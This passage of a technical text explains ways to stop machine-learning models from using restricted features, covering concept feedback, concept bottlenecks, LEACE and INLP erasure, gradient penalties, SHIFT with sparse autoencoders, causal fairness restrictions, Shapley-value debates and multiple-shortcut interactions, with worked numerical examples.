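Deep feature reweighting corrects only the last layer, but other methods act on the activations inside the network. They can also restrict features such as colour, writing style or a person's implied gender, which a mask cannot isolate because they share pixels or words with features the model needs.

### Pixel feedback and concept feedback

In ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, each digit has its own colour in the training images, but the colours are shuffled or reversed in the test images. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) report in *Right for the Right Concept* that a standard network scored 100% in training and 23% on the test. Its heatmap highlighted the digit, as a supervisor would want, but did not show that the network was using the colour.

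They built a harder test, CLEVR-Hans, from computer-generated scenes of several objects. The smaller version has three classes with 3,000 training images each. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and in training the large cube is always grey. Scenes in the second contain a small sphere and a small metal cube, and in training the small sphere is always metal. The third class has no shortcut. In the test images, the large cube's colour and the small sphere's material vary. The larger version has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts.

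Stammer and colleagues gave a standard image network pixel feedback, which consisted of masks of the relevant objects and a loss that pulled the network's heatmaps towards them. They compared it with a network in two parts. The first part turns the image into a table, with a row for each object and columns for attributes such as shape, size, material and colour. The second part predicts the class from the table. Its attributions belong to entries such as "grey", so a supervisor can mark those entries as she would mark pixels. The simulated supervisor marked the entries that the true class rule uses. Test accuracy was:

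| Training | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Standard network, pixel feedback | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Two-part network | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Two-part network, concept feedback | 91.3% | 95.0% |

All four scored at least 96% on validation images that still contained the shortcuts. With three classes, pixel feedback moved the heatmaps to the right objects but hardly changed accuracy, while concept feedback added almost 10 percentage points. With seven classes, pixel feedback added 4.8 points and concept feedback 4.0. Some of those classes depend on an object's position, which may be easier to convey with a mask.

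The two-part network also had much of its lead before any feedback. Its first part had already learned from scenes with labelled object attributes, which is a lot of extra supervision. Stammer and colleagues kept that part fixed and corrected only the second.

Concept feedback can also apply to every image at once. In another test, the supervisor gave one rule, that grey should never matter, and training penalised the gradients on the "grey" entries. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally large, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied considerably between runs, but a supervisor who checked only the class she was trying to repair would have missed this drop.

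### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The two-part network works like a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts scores for named concepts and then makes its decision from those scores alone. If the second part is linear, the output is

$$\hat y = b + \sum_k w_k\, c_k(x)$$

where $c_k(x)$ is the score for concept $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. To restrict a concept, the supervisor sets its weight to zero, much as she could with the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

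Cutting the weight on a concept's score removes only the influence that passes through that score. The other scores may also carry information about the concept, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a skin-lesion model has one score for coloured patches and another for irregular borders, and the supervisor cuts the weight on patches. The border score might be 0.9 for an irregular border without a patch and 0.8 for the same border with one. Both round to 1, so the score appears to detect borders perfectly. But if its weight is 20, the patch still lowers the output by 2.

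Training the two parts together encourages leakage, because anything in the scores that helps predict the label lowers the loss. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, but a permitted concept could still act as a proxy if the developer retrained the second part without the patch score.

An experiment by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Feature Circuits* suggests how much information about a concept can get through a restriction. They trained classifiers to predict profession from biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, where predictions that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time. An ordinary classifier's predictions matched gender in 87.4% of cases and profession in only 61.9%. A classifier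 that received only scores for how closely each biography matched various concepts matched profession in 83.3% of cases, but still matched gender in 60.1%.

### Projecting out a direction

Linear erasure works on networks that have no built-in concept scores. It assumes that the concept corresponds to a direction in the activations and removes that direction.

Suppose a network represents each biography with two numbers. A medical biography contributes (1, 1) and an academic one (−1, −1). The person's gender adds 1 to the first number for a woman and subtracts 1 for a man. All four kinds of biography are equally common:

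| Biography | Original | After one probe projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, medical | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, academic | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, medical | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Man, academic | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept. It then removes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weights, and repeats both steps until a new probe does no better than chance. In this example, the first number minus the second is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so the first probe has weights (1, −1). Projecting out that direction gives the third column. Gender still shifts both numbers by 1, so a second probe can detect it. Because all the points now lie on one line, the second projection moves every biography to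 (0, 0), which removes gender along with all the other information in the two numbers.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step here. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $c$ holds the covariance of each activation with the concept. The calculation has three steps:

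1. Find $c$, which points from one group's average to the other's. With women coded as 1 and men as −1, it is (1, 0).
2. Use $\Sigma$ to find the best linear estimate of the concept. In this case the fraction in the formula equals $x_1 - x_2$.
3. Subtract that multiple of $c$ from the activation.

The result is $(x_2, x_2)$, which removes gender and leaves medical and academic biographies as far apart as before. Deleting the first number would also make the groups' averages equal, but the mean squared change to the activations would be 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no other affine transformation makes the averages equal with a smaller mean squared change.

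The difference is larger in real networks. LEACE eliminated 17 dimensions to remove 18 part-of-speech categories from a layer of the language model BERT. INLP eliminated 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the categories better than always guessing the most common one.

### Probes that remove the wrong features

INLP also depends on the probe learning the concept itself, which the probe may not do. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use features of the main task even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

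A second example shows why. The first number now encodes only gender, and the second only profession. Medical women are at (1, 1), academic women at (3, −1), academic men at (−1, −1) and medical men at (−3, 1). The first number alone separates women from men, with the nearest biographies 1 from the boundary. A probe with equal weights on both numbers also separates them, but with every biography 1.41 from the boundary. Many training methods favor the boundary with the larger margin, so they give weight to profession.

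Projecting out this probe's direction changes the second number from $p$ to $(p - g)/2$, where $g$ is the gender number. A profession classifier that used only the second number, and so didn't use gender before the projection, would now be as sensitive to gender as to profession.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so correct removal would have changed nothing. In one test, the task was to recognise contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. At every tested level of correlation between contradiction and negation words, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

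Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used a synthetic task in which the classifier had to detect number words and the concept to remove was sentence length. They measured the effect of length when accuracy first began to drop, with the two labels agreeing in 80% of examples. Changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started.

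They also tested adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its task while preventing a probe from detecting the concept. This reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words, and made no significant difference on the tweets. It could also make a classifier start using the concept when it had previously ignored it.

### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE trains no probe, so it avoids the margin problem. It guarantees that, after erasure, no linear predictor can use the activations to predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant prediction. This holds for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise. The guarantee is equivalent to every group having the same average activation.

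A classifier can sometimes tell two groups apart even when their average activations are equal. Suppose an activation is 0 for all men, and for women it is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy would give everyone the same answer, but one with its threshold set by hand at 0.5 would classify 87.5% of a balanced group correctly. If one group's values were instead ±1 and the other's ±2, with both signs equally common, the averages would still be equal, but a nonlinear classifier could separate the groups perfectly.

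Small neural networks can still predict an attribute well after LEACE has hidden it from linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four networks, testing 85 pairings of a task with an attribute to hide. On new images, linear classifiers predicted the hidden attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the network, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The linear scores were slightly above the chance level of 0.5 because LEACE's guarantee against linear prediction holds exactly only on the data used to fit it.

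Later layers of a deep network are nonlinear, so they can reconstruct a concept after it is erased from one layer. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from each layer in order. It fits LEACE to one layer, applies it, and passes the altered activations to the next layer before fitting again, because each change affects all later layers.

Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. This shows that the model relied on the scrubbed directions, although removing a concept so central to language is a severe test. In Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. This is worse than the 2.66 expected from guessing by word-piece frequencies alone, so scrubbing seems to have damaged more than the model's knowledge of parts of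 speech.

### Equal averages and influence

*LEACE* also shows that every linear classifier on the erased activations has the same average output for each group. This resembles the requirement of equal approval rates, which would have ruled out the lender's income-only rule. LEACE therefore limits a form of statistical dependence, not influence. In the training set of male professors and female nurses, gender and profession have identical labels, so erasing gender would also prevent a linear classifier from learning profession.

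When the correlation is weaker, the classifier may still work but treat people within a profession differently. *LEACE* measured how often a BERT-based classifier recognised the right profession for women and for men. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the final classifier on the erased activations brought accuracy back to 78.1% but increased the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

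He and colleagues explained this effect and measured it on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. In these data, 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. A perfect classifier that scores 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would therefore average 0.88 on images with a tube and 0.11 on the rest. LEACE forces these averages to be equal, so a linear classifier that still detects collapsed lungs must compensate, for instance by giving patients with tubes lower scores than others with the same diagnosis.

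Before erasure, a linear classifier distinguished collapsed lungs from images with neither condition at an AUC of 0.949 when the patient had a tube and 0.886 when the patient did not. LEACE lowered these figures to 0.614 and 0.808, so collapsed lungs became harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one.

He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes the average difference between images with and without tubes separately within each diagnosis. The table gives AUCs for embeddings from a network trained on chest X-rays:

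| What the classifier detects | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, better of the two types | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of the linear accuracy that LEACE lost, and tubes were about as hard to detect among images with the same diagnosis as they were with LEACE. It is closer to the right restriction for a supervisor who wants the tube not to affect the diagnosis, because it permits whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube. But it needs labels for both the diagnosis and the tube, including for rare combinations, and only 170 images in the dataset showed a tube without a collapsed lung. Neither method comes close to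 hiding the tube from a nonlinear classifier.

He and colleagues focus mainly on privacy, so these tests measure what a classifier can find in the embeddings, not what a diagnostic model uses.

### Penalising sensitivity to a concept

Erasure changes the activations and leaves the network's weights as they were. RR-ClArC, a method from *From Hope to Safety* (2023), instead retrains the network to respond less to the concept. It applies the idea of the gradient penalty to a direction in the activations. If $a$ is a layer's activations and $h$ is the concept's direction, the extra loss has the form

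$$\lambda\left(h^\top \nabla_a f(a)\right)^2$$

which is large when a small step along $h$ would change the output.

The choice of direction matters as much as it does for erasure. In the first biography example, the difference between the groups' averages points along (1, 0). Penalising sensitivity in that direction leads a linear classifier to use only the second number, which depends on profession and not gender. Penalising sensitivity in the probe's direction, (1, −1), would favour equal weights on both numbers, so a medical woman would score 3 but a medical man would score 1. *From Hope to Safety* compared ways of finding the direction and used signal-based ones, which follow how the activations vary with the concept, because they matched the planted artefacts best.

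It then compared RR-ClArC with ordinary fine-tuning, the pixel-level gradient penalty, and two earlier methods that alter activations along the concept's direction. RR-ClArC gave the best balance between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on images with the artefact. The pixel penalty moved the model's attention to the object only when the artefact had a definite location. The earlier activation methods improved accuracy on most tasks but usually reduced sensitivity to the concept only slightly.

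TCAV measured sensitivity as the share of examples whose output would rise with a small step along the concept's direction. RR-ClArC brought this share close to 0.5, so the concept raised the output about as often as it lowered it. A model still sensitive to the concept could also score 0.5 if the concept strongly raised half its outputs and strongly lowered the rest, so accuracy on images with the artefact is better evidence that behaviour changed.

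The penalty can lower accuracy on clean images. *From Hope to Safety* predicts some loss because the artefact's direction may overlap with those of useful concepts, which the penalty then suppresses too. For example, suppose the directions for a coloured patch and for reddened skin each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. A linear classifier whose weights equal the redness direction also responds to patches with a strength of 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the patch direction from its weights removes that response, but also reduces its response to redness from 1 to 0.64. Larger weights could restore the response to redness but would also amplify noise.

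A medical follow-up, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), covers endoscopy images and heart recordings, and adds an artificial timestamp to endoscopy images in the "disease" class. It shows that finding examples of an artefact can be difficult. In one test, with the artefact in 50% of the samples, spectral relevance analysis grouped the affected samples together, but they looked like typical members of the class. A supervisor who checked only the outliers would have missed the examples needed to define the direction.

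### Removing features from a language model

The methods so far require someone to name the concept and supply examples of it. SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced, lets a person look through the features a classifier uses and remove the ones that should not matter. It relies on sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite a layer's activations as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

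Each $v_i$ is a direction the autoencoder learned, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength in this text. Training keeps most strengths at zero, which tends to produce directions that respond to something a person can recognise. The constant term is $b$, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder does not reproduce.

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects.
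2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes more likely.
3. Set the features judged irrelevant to zero.
4. If needed, retrain the classifier with those features still at zero.

Marks and colleagues tried this on the classifier trained on male professors and female nurses, which used a 70-million-parameter language model called Pythia-70M. The first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as one that promoted words associated with women. On the balanced test set, the results were:

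| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removal of 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses. Reweighting could not have done this, because it needs examples from those groups and there were none. The results are also good evidence about the classifier's behaviour, because gender and profession were independent in the test data.

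Individual neurons were much less useful. People could interpret almost none of them, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to select the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Even with that advantage, removing these neurons left the classifier dependent on gender. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so removing it can damage useful information while leaving the unwanted concept elsewhere in the network.

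The test favoured SHIFT in some respects. Marks and colleagues had chosen gender as the shortcut, so they knew what to look for, and gendered words are easy to recognise. A person who didn't know the shortcut, or who was judging features for something subtler such as writing style, might make more mistakes. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and a person can't inspect what is missing. Training them for a larger model takes considerable computation, though developers can reuse them for other tasks.

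The retraining step used the original biographies, in which gender still predicted profession perfectly. With the 55 features held at zero, training could not make the classifier rely on them, and the classifier improved mainly by using profession. In the earlier regression, by contrast, deleting a column and retraining made the model rely on a proxy. The outcome depends on whether the model can still easily infer the restricted concept from the remaining features.

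A developer could hold a concept at zero from the start of fine-tuning, before the model comes to depend on it. *LEACE* proposes building concept scrubbing into training for this purpose. The paper leaves open whether the model would instead learn to encode the concept in a nonlinear form that neither a linear probe nor LEACE would detect.

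## When the restricted feature is entangled with a legitimate one

Erasing chest-tube information from an X-ray network's activations also made the network worse at detecting collapsed lungs, because most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung. The same difficulty arises in tables and text whenever a restricted feature is correlated with a core feature or helps to cause it. The amount of accuracy lost depends on what the supervisor asks for. "The model must not use age" could require zero influence or independence, meaning that the model's output has no statistical dependence on age. People often confuse the two, although they can reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

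### Zero influence and independence

Suppose the outcome $y$ equals a core feature $c$. The restricted feature $z$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $c$, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. A model that predicts $\hat y = c$ makes no errors without using $z$, so the influence of $z$ can be reduced to zero with no loss of accuracy. But the model's predictions still have a correlation of $\rho$ with $z$.

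To remove that correlation, a linear model has to subtract the part of $c$ that $z$ predicts:

$$\hat y = c - \rho z$$

The error is then $\rho z$, which has variance $\rho^2$, so the model explains $1 - \rho^2$ of the variance in $y$. No other linear model whose predictions are uncorrelated with $z$ explains more.

| Correlation of $c$ and $z$ | Weight on $z$ under independence | Variance explained |
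|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.19 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

The independent model also violates zero influence. If $c$ is income and $z$ is age, two applicants with the same income get different scores because their ages differ, which may be what the lender wanted to prevent. Only a constant prediction has both properties, because zero influence sets the weight on $z$ to 0, and the prediction is then uncorrelated with $z$ only if the weight on $c$ is also 0.

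### When the data cannot tell them apart

If $\rho = 1$, then $c$ and $z$ are always equal in training, and every model of the form $wc + (1-w)z$ fits perfectly. The training data would be the same whether $c$ or $z$ determined the outcome. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a 2022 proof by Lin and colleagues that identifying the shortcut from such data alone is impossible in general.

Training still selects one of these models, regardless of which feature is legitimate. When the classes are perfectly separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the linear classifier with the widest margin, which here weights each feature in proportion to its size. If $c$ is encoded as ±1 and $z$ as ±2, their weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 and their contributions to the score are in the ratio 1 to 4. The model's prediction therefore follows $z$ if the two disagree after training.

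A counterfactual input would supply the missing information. So would a single kind of example in which $c$ and $z$ conflict, or a mask if the two occupy different positions.

When the correlation $\rho$ between the two features is just below 1, their effects can be separated, but this takes many more examples. In a linear regression with noisy outcomes, it takes $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many examples to estimate the weight of $c$ as precisely as if the features were uncorrelated. That is about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99.

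### When the restricted feature causes the core feature

If $z$ causes $c$, some of the effect of $z$ on the outcome passes through $c$, and the supervisor has to decide whether that part is acceptable. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) discusses a university where gender affects which course people apply for, and the course affects their chance of admission. Admission is then associated with gender, but one can still judge that the choice of course is not an unfair outcome. *SPARC* (2024) notes that some diseases occur mostly in one gender, so forbidding gender from affecting a diagnosis at all would be too strict.

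Path-specific restrictions let the supervisor allow a feature to influence a decision along some causal paths and forbid it along others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines them by a thought experiment in which a person's gender changes and the other variables are updated in causal order. Only the forbidden paths carry the change, while the rest carry the original value, and the decision must stay the same. If the supervisor forbids all paths, this becomes counterfactual fairness, which requires the same decision after gender and everything it affects have changed.

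An invented admissions model shows why the choice matters. Let $z$ be 1 for men and 0 for women. The chosen course's admission rate, in standard units, is $c_1 = 0.5z + u_1$. The rating in the applicant's reference is $c_2 = 0.4z + u_2$, where the 0.4 comes from biased referees. Neither $u_1$ nor $u_2$ depends on gender.

| Restriction | Model | Total effect of gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | $c_1 + c_2 + 0.3z$ | 1.2 |
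| Zero influence with other inputs fixed | $c_1 + c_2$ | 0.9 |
| No direct effect and none through references | $c_1 + c_2 - 0.4z$ | 0.5 |
| No effect along any path | $c_1 + c_2 - 0.9z$ | 0 |

The zero-influence model passes on the referees' bias. To remove it, the model must take gender as an input with a weight of −0.4, much as Grabowicz and colleagues corrected a discriminatory salary before using it. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) notes that an earlier method has to average over every variable that the attribute affects along an unfair path. Here, averaging would discard the whole reference, including $u_2$, which is unrelated to gender.

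The correction is only as accurate as the figure of 0.4. The supervisor can't tell from an association between gender and ratings how much of it is bias, so she needs evidence from outside the admissions data or an assumption she is willing to defend.

### Counterfactual invariance

The tone of a review or the genre of a film has no input column, so it isn't clear what holding the other inputs fixed would mean. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the process that produced the input. Let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if the restricted feature $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had been equal. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

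$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For example, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change a prediction of how many readers will find a review helpful.

Nobody observes the same review written in both tones, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be tested on ordinary data. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the reverse.

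A film's star rating causes the text of its review, because the reviewer writes to explain the rating. An invariant model must then satisfy $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, meaning that its predictions are independent of genre among films with the same rating. Suppose half of all ratings are +1 and half are −1, and 90% of films in one genre are rated +1, compared with 10% in the other. A model that uses only words such as "brilliant", which depend on the rating and not on genre, might output the rating plus some noise. Its average output would be 0.8 for one genre and −0.8 for the other. Requiring the same average output for both genres would rule out this model, even though changing the genre never changes its prediction. Removing the chest tube's average separately within each diagnosis worked better for a similar reason.

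With helpfulness votes, the text comes before the label. If a hidden common cause such as product type links tone to votes, the condition is $f(X) \perp Z$, without conditioning on the label. Comparing only reviews with the same number of votes would create an association between detail and tone. Suppose detailed reviews and book reviews both get more votes, and book reviews tend to be positive. Among reviews with many votes, those with little detail are then more likely to be about books, and therefore positive. If the link between tone and votes instead comes from how the data was selected, and is purely spurious, the right condition is $f(X) \perp Z$ within each label.

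To enforce these conditions, Veitch and colleagues penalized the distance between the model's output distributions for different values of $Z$, measured either overall or within each label. They fine-tuned BERT on Amazon clothing reviews with a signal planted in the words "the" and "a". The label was the review's score, so the within-label penalty was the right one. Switching the signal changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels with that penalty and 2.8% with the overall penalty, which also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy when it was strong.

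In another test, the model predicted whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, and tone was the restricted feature. The product's category affects the text, so the within-label penalty was again the right one. Swapping positive and negative adjectives showed that the overall penalty had made the model more sensitive to tone. A supervisor who gets the causal direction wrong can therefore increase the model's reliance on the restricted feature.

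Passing either test doesn't prove invariance. For example, a lender could approve young applicants with even file numbers and old applicants with odd ones. If its approval rate is 50% at every age, its decisions are independent of age, but moving any applicant from one age group to the other would reverse that applicant's decision.

Counterfactual invariance can also forbid too much. Veitch and colleagues observe that enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. An invariant model can't use the detail that enthusiasm adds, even if that detail would improve its predictions everywhere. A supervisor who is willing to let tone affect predicted helpfulness through detail needs a path-specific restriction.

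### Influence on people who cannot exist

Even when age has its own column, resampling it while holding years of employment fixed can produce an impossible applicant. Researchers disagree about whether the model's response to such an applicant is meaningful. The dispute is mostly about interventional (marginal) and observational (conditional) Shapley values.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the marginal version. It distinguishes a real person's features from the numbers entered into the software. Someone can enter a different age regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world, and the software will still return an answer, so the only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs cause the output.

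Their main example is a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, in data where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and each is 0 or 1 half the time. Under the conditional version, for a person with 1 for both, learning $x_2$ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 because it reveals $x_1$, and learning it second adds nothing. The average of these two increases is 0.25, so $x_2$ gets that much credit although the model never reads it. The marginal version gives it 0.

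Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management, objecting that the marginal version tests models where no data exist and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. For example, a model might compute $10 \times \text{age} - 9 \times \text{employment}$, with both features in standard units and a correlation of 0.99. Someone one unit above average on both gets a score of 1. The marginal attributions are 10 and −9, and the conditional ones are about 0.6 and 0.4. The marginal attributions correctly show what would happen if a clerk mistyped the age, but they reveal little about how scores differ between real applicants.

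Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between conditional and marginal values depends on the question, but one of their results weakens the case for conditional values even in scientific work. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values found more of the 40 than marginal values did when the model was a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes, helped marginal values find more of them. Chen and colleagues judged using conditional values and switching to an elastic net similarly effective, but fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

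*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes serious problems with both conditional values, which require an extra model of how the features relate, and marginal values, which depend on unfamiliar inputs. It also notes that some researchers welcome credit for unused features as a sign of indirect influence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between conditional and marginal values as controversial.

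The marginal version is still the better fit for enforcing zero influence, for the reason given under attribution penalties. Redrawing only plausible ages can hide the reliance that the supervisor is looking for. In the credit example, age and income agree in 95% of cases. Redrawing age from its overall distribution changes the age-only rule's decision half the time. Redrawing it only from people with the same income changes the decision just 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), and this figure approaches 0 as the correlation approaches 1, even though the rule uses only age.

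### Suppressing one shortcut can expose another

A core feature may also be entangled with several shortcuts at once. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. Each image shows a car, which the model must classify as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background matches the car's class 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both match in 90.25% of images, and neither does in 0.25%.

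Li and colleagues compared accuracy on images distributed like the training set with accuracy on images where the background, the object or both conflicted with the car. The table gives the loss in percentage points for Group DRO, which trains for the worst-scoring group:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
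| Background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both sets of labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Using labels for one shortcut reduced the loss from that shortcut but more than doubled the loss from the other. This happened with all four label-based methods, though the effect was milder with deep feature reweighting.

Methods that infer the labels had a related problem, because the network learned the shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL infers groups from an early version of the model, so it reduced reliance on the background when it used the model from the first pass and on the object when it used the model from the second. Each time, the loss from the other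 shortcut grew.

Li and colleagues also found a natural case in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures, which reduces reliance on texture, increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this increase amounts to three pictures and is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results.

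Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image resembles, and the last layers are weighted accordingly. On UrbanCars, this cut the losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with ordinary accuracy at 96.7%. The method doesn't need labels for each image, but someone has to know which shortcuts exist and how to alter them.

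*Peel, Don't Whack* offers an explanation in which the model need not rely more on the remaining shortcut at all. In its simplified linear model, each feature that supports the right answer adds its log odds to the score, and each one that conflicts subtracts them. Suppose the car's shape indicates the right class 90% of the time, which is worth 2.20, and each shortcut does so 95% of the time, which is worth 2.94. These are the scores when the shape is right, with a negative score meaning a wrong answer:

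| Conflicting feature | Ordinary training | Object suppressed | Both suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Object | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Under ordinary training, a matching object cancels out a misleading background. Suppressing the object removes this effect, so the model gets these images wrong even though the weight of the background hasn't changed. The worst-case score still improves, from −3.69 to −0.75. The UrbanCars results follow this pattern, with all eight combinations of a method and a single set of labels raising accuracy on images where both shortcuts conflicted.

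The paper discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory and draft the proofs, so its experiments are a useful check. On bird photographs with both a background and a watermark shortcut, suppressing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark conflicted, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Suppressing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. One prediction failed in a test with four shortcuts, where groups that should have been unaffected lost 8.5 points, apparently because the shortcuts had been helping the model classify images in which the core feature was unclear.

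Other papers treat the mechanism as less certain. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for several shortcuts at once, says it is unknown how these interact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts, so they could miss a switch to an unknown one.

### What the supervisor can do

The cheapest response is often to weaken the demand. A supervisor who asked for independence may find that zero influence, or a block on one unfair path, is what she needs. If she does want to limit statistical dependence, she can allow a little of it. In the linear example at the start of this section, the best model whose predictions have a correlation of $r$ with $z$ (for $r$ between 0 and $\rho$) explains this share of the variance:

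$$\left(r\rho + \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-\rho^2)}\right)^2$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, the share is 0.19 with no correlation allowed, 0.47 with a correlation of 0.3, and 0.68 with a correlation of 0.5.

If the demand has to stay, she can collect examples in which the features disagree, or create them by editing existing ones. Their quality matters as much as their quantity, because an edit that accidentally changes the core feature but keeps the old label teaches the model to ignore that feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* calculates what share of such bad edits its linear model can tolerate. If the core feature is right 95% of the time and one remaining shortcut is right 90% of the time, the model fails once 5.6% of the edits are bad. If no shortcut remains, the limit is 50%.

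The real limit on bad edits can be lower than predicted. In the bird experiment with only the background suppressed, the paper's predicted tolerance was 10%, but 5% of bad edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Recalculating afterwards to allow for the unequal class sizes gave a limit of 3%. It is therefore worth checking a random sample of the edits by hand before training.

The remaining option is to accept a loss of accuracy and state its size. In the car example with log odds, a model that uses the shape and both shortcuts is right on 98.8% of images like those in training, while a model that uses only the shape is right on 90%. More data of the same kind can't close this gap, because the shape is misleading in 10% of images. But if backgrounds and objects stopped predicting the class, the model that uses them would fall to 70%, while the shape-only model would stay at 90%.

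## Testing whether the model has stopped using the feature

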